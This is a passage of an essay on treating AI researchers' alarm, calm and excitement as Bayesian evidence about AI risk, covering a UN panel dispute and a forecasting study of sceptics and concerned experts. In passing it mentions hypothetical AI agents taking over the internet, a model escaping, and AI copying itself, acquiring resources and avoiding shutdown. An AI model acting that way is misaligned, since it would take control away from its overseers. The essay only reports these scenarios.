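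Sharp also accuses AI leaders of raising the alarm whatever the evidence. He recalls that in 2019 Dario Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, was too dangerous to release. If a researcher would be alarmed in 95% of cases where the danger was real and 90% of cases where it wasn't, her alarm should raise a listener's estimate of the danger only from 5% to 5.3%. One false alarm can't establish that Amodei's alarm is this uninformative, because a critic would also have to count the models that didn't alarm him.

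The charge that these fears are "unfalsifiable" doesn't fit all of them either. Sharp himself quotes Amodei's worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The phrase "could be capable" leaves some room for argument, but by September 2027 people will be able to judge whether agents came anywhere near that capability.

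Sharp advises treating people at the leading AI companies as activists who are "sometimes right but often wrong". Readers can accept that description and still take them seriously. In the worked example, a single alarm is false 86% of the time but still justifies nearly tripling the estimate.

### Excitement and calm

If a researcher's alarm would raise the listener's estimate, her calm has to lower it. In the example, the researcher stays calm in 40% of cases where there is a flaw and 80% of cases where there isn't, so her calm halves the odds of a flaw and lowers his estimate from 5% to 2.6%. Someone who raises his estimate whenever a researcher is afraid, but ignores researchers who are calm, will become more worried over time even if AI is safe.

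A researcher's silence is weaker evidence of safety than stated calm. If only a third of alarmed researchers say so in public, because the rest fear for their jobs or reputations, public alarm would occur in 20% of cases with a flaw and about 7% of cases without one. Hearing alarm would still multiply the odds of a flaw by 3, but hearing nothing would lower the listener's estimate only from 5% to 4.3%. Stated calm is also weaker evidence if the speaker would be calm regardless. For example, an executive who calls every new model safe provides almost no evidence by saying so again.

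Excitement is mainly evidence about capability and benefits, and it can be a reason to think the risk is higher. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is a major advance, and that a disaster is 10% likely if it is and 2% likely if it isn't. He therefore puts the chance of a disaster at 3.6%. An engineer who has used the model is thrilled, and he thinks she is twice as likely to be thrilled by a major advance as by a lesser model. His 20% rises to 33%, and his estimate of a disaster rises to about 4.7%. If he relied on the affect heuristic instead, her enthusiasm would make him feel good about the model, and he would lower his estimate of a disaster.

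A researcher's excitement about a model should change someone else's estimate more if she is hard to impress and has no shares in the company that made it, and less if she has been equally thrilled by every model for five years.

### The dispute on the United Nations panel

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, several members of the UN's International Scientific Panel on AI objected to the language of recent warnings about AI (*UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, The Straits Times, 2026). The panel is an independent body that works to improve scientific understanding of AI and inform the UN's deliberations. A journalist asked about the warnings, particularly Jacob Coxon's claim that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that scientists should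 work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

Maria Ressa, an investigative reporter and Nobel Peace Prize winner, complained that people had long talked about AI risk as if either everyone would die or it didn't really matter. Ten days earlier, Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, had warned that blind belief in predictions of extinction would make people miss economic and social upheaval. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this effect in their experiments with individual readers.

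Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from that knowledge, where experts still disagree. The Hugging Face attack is something scientists know about, while the claim that future models will do something similar on a scale nobody can stop is an extrapolation. A researcher can be right about the attack but wrong about what it implies, and a listener who hears only that she is terrified can't tell which of the two frightens her.

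Bengio also said that shouting is a poor tactic because other people can shout too. Another problem is that if researchers learn that only apocalyptic language gets attention, more of them will use it when the evidence is weak. If they came to use it in 90% of cases where the danger was real and 60% of cases where it wasn't, the factor would fall from 3 to 1.5, and a researcher with alarming evidence would have no stronger language to use.

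Barral's advice also has a drawback. If scientists always sounded calm, listeners would lose whatever information the scientists' fear contains. Her employer is also among the companies that would benefit from a calmer public. Bengio's proposal avoids losing that information because he asked for a discussion of both the severity of the risks and the uncertainty about them.

### Keeping a feeling apart from an estimate

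Researchers can make their alarm more useful by recording forecasts before they see the evidence. A forecast needs an event, a date and a probability. Ideally, the researcher also records how much each outcome would change her estimate of catastrophe, because someone who is already afraid can interpret almost any result as confirmation. If she has written that the model escaping would raise her estimate, she has to accept that its failing to escape would lower it.

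Before testers run a simulated attack, they can set a threshold by deciding how many successes in ten attempts would count as dangerous and what they would then do. Without a threshold, a team can treat one success as a catastrophe because it is frightened, or explain away five because it is excited. Testers may still choose a bad threshold, and a company can change it later, but outsiders will at least see the change.

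*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that anyone who discusses an AI risk also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers give two numbers. "Belief" is the support for the outcome, and "plausibility" is 100% minus the support for the opposite. Suppose two researchers both estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe. One has strong evidence against it, so her range runs from 5% to 15%. The other has little evidence either way, so his runs from 5% to 90%. From the 10% alone, readers couldn't tell that his estimate is mostly a guess.

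### Sceptics and worried experts in one project

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the researchers found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

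They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

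The concerned group's estimates fell slightly, but not clearly because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said it was because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

The two groups agreed about how capable AI would become but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

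Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers by about 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to just one group, so evidence that would change the sceptics' estimates might barely affect those of the concerned participants, and vice versa.

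Some sceptics nevertheless thought the risk serious. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as to a 25% chance. That is reasonable if a 1% chance already justifies everything a government could usefully do. Otherwise, it looks like the neglect of probability that Sunstein describes.

Another highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though participants might also just defer to their friends. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations or determine how much of the disagreement came from motives other than evidence.

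Such small changes in belief are not unusual when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could often test their theories against each other in an experiment, but the AI forecasters had no comparable test for a catastrophe that might be decades away.
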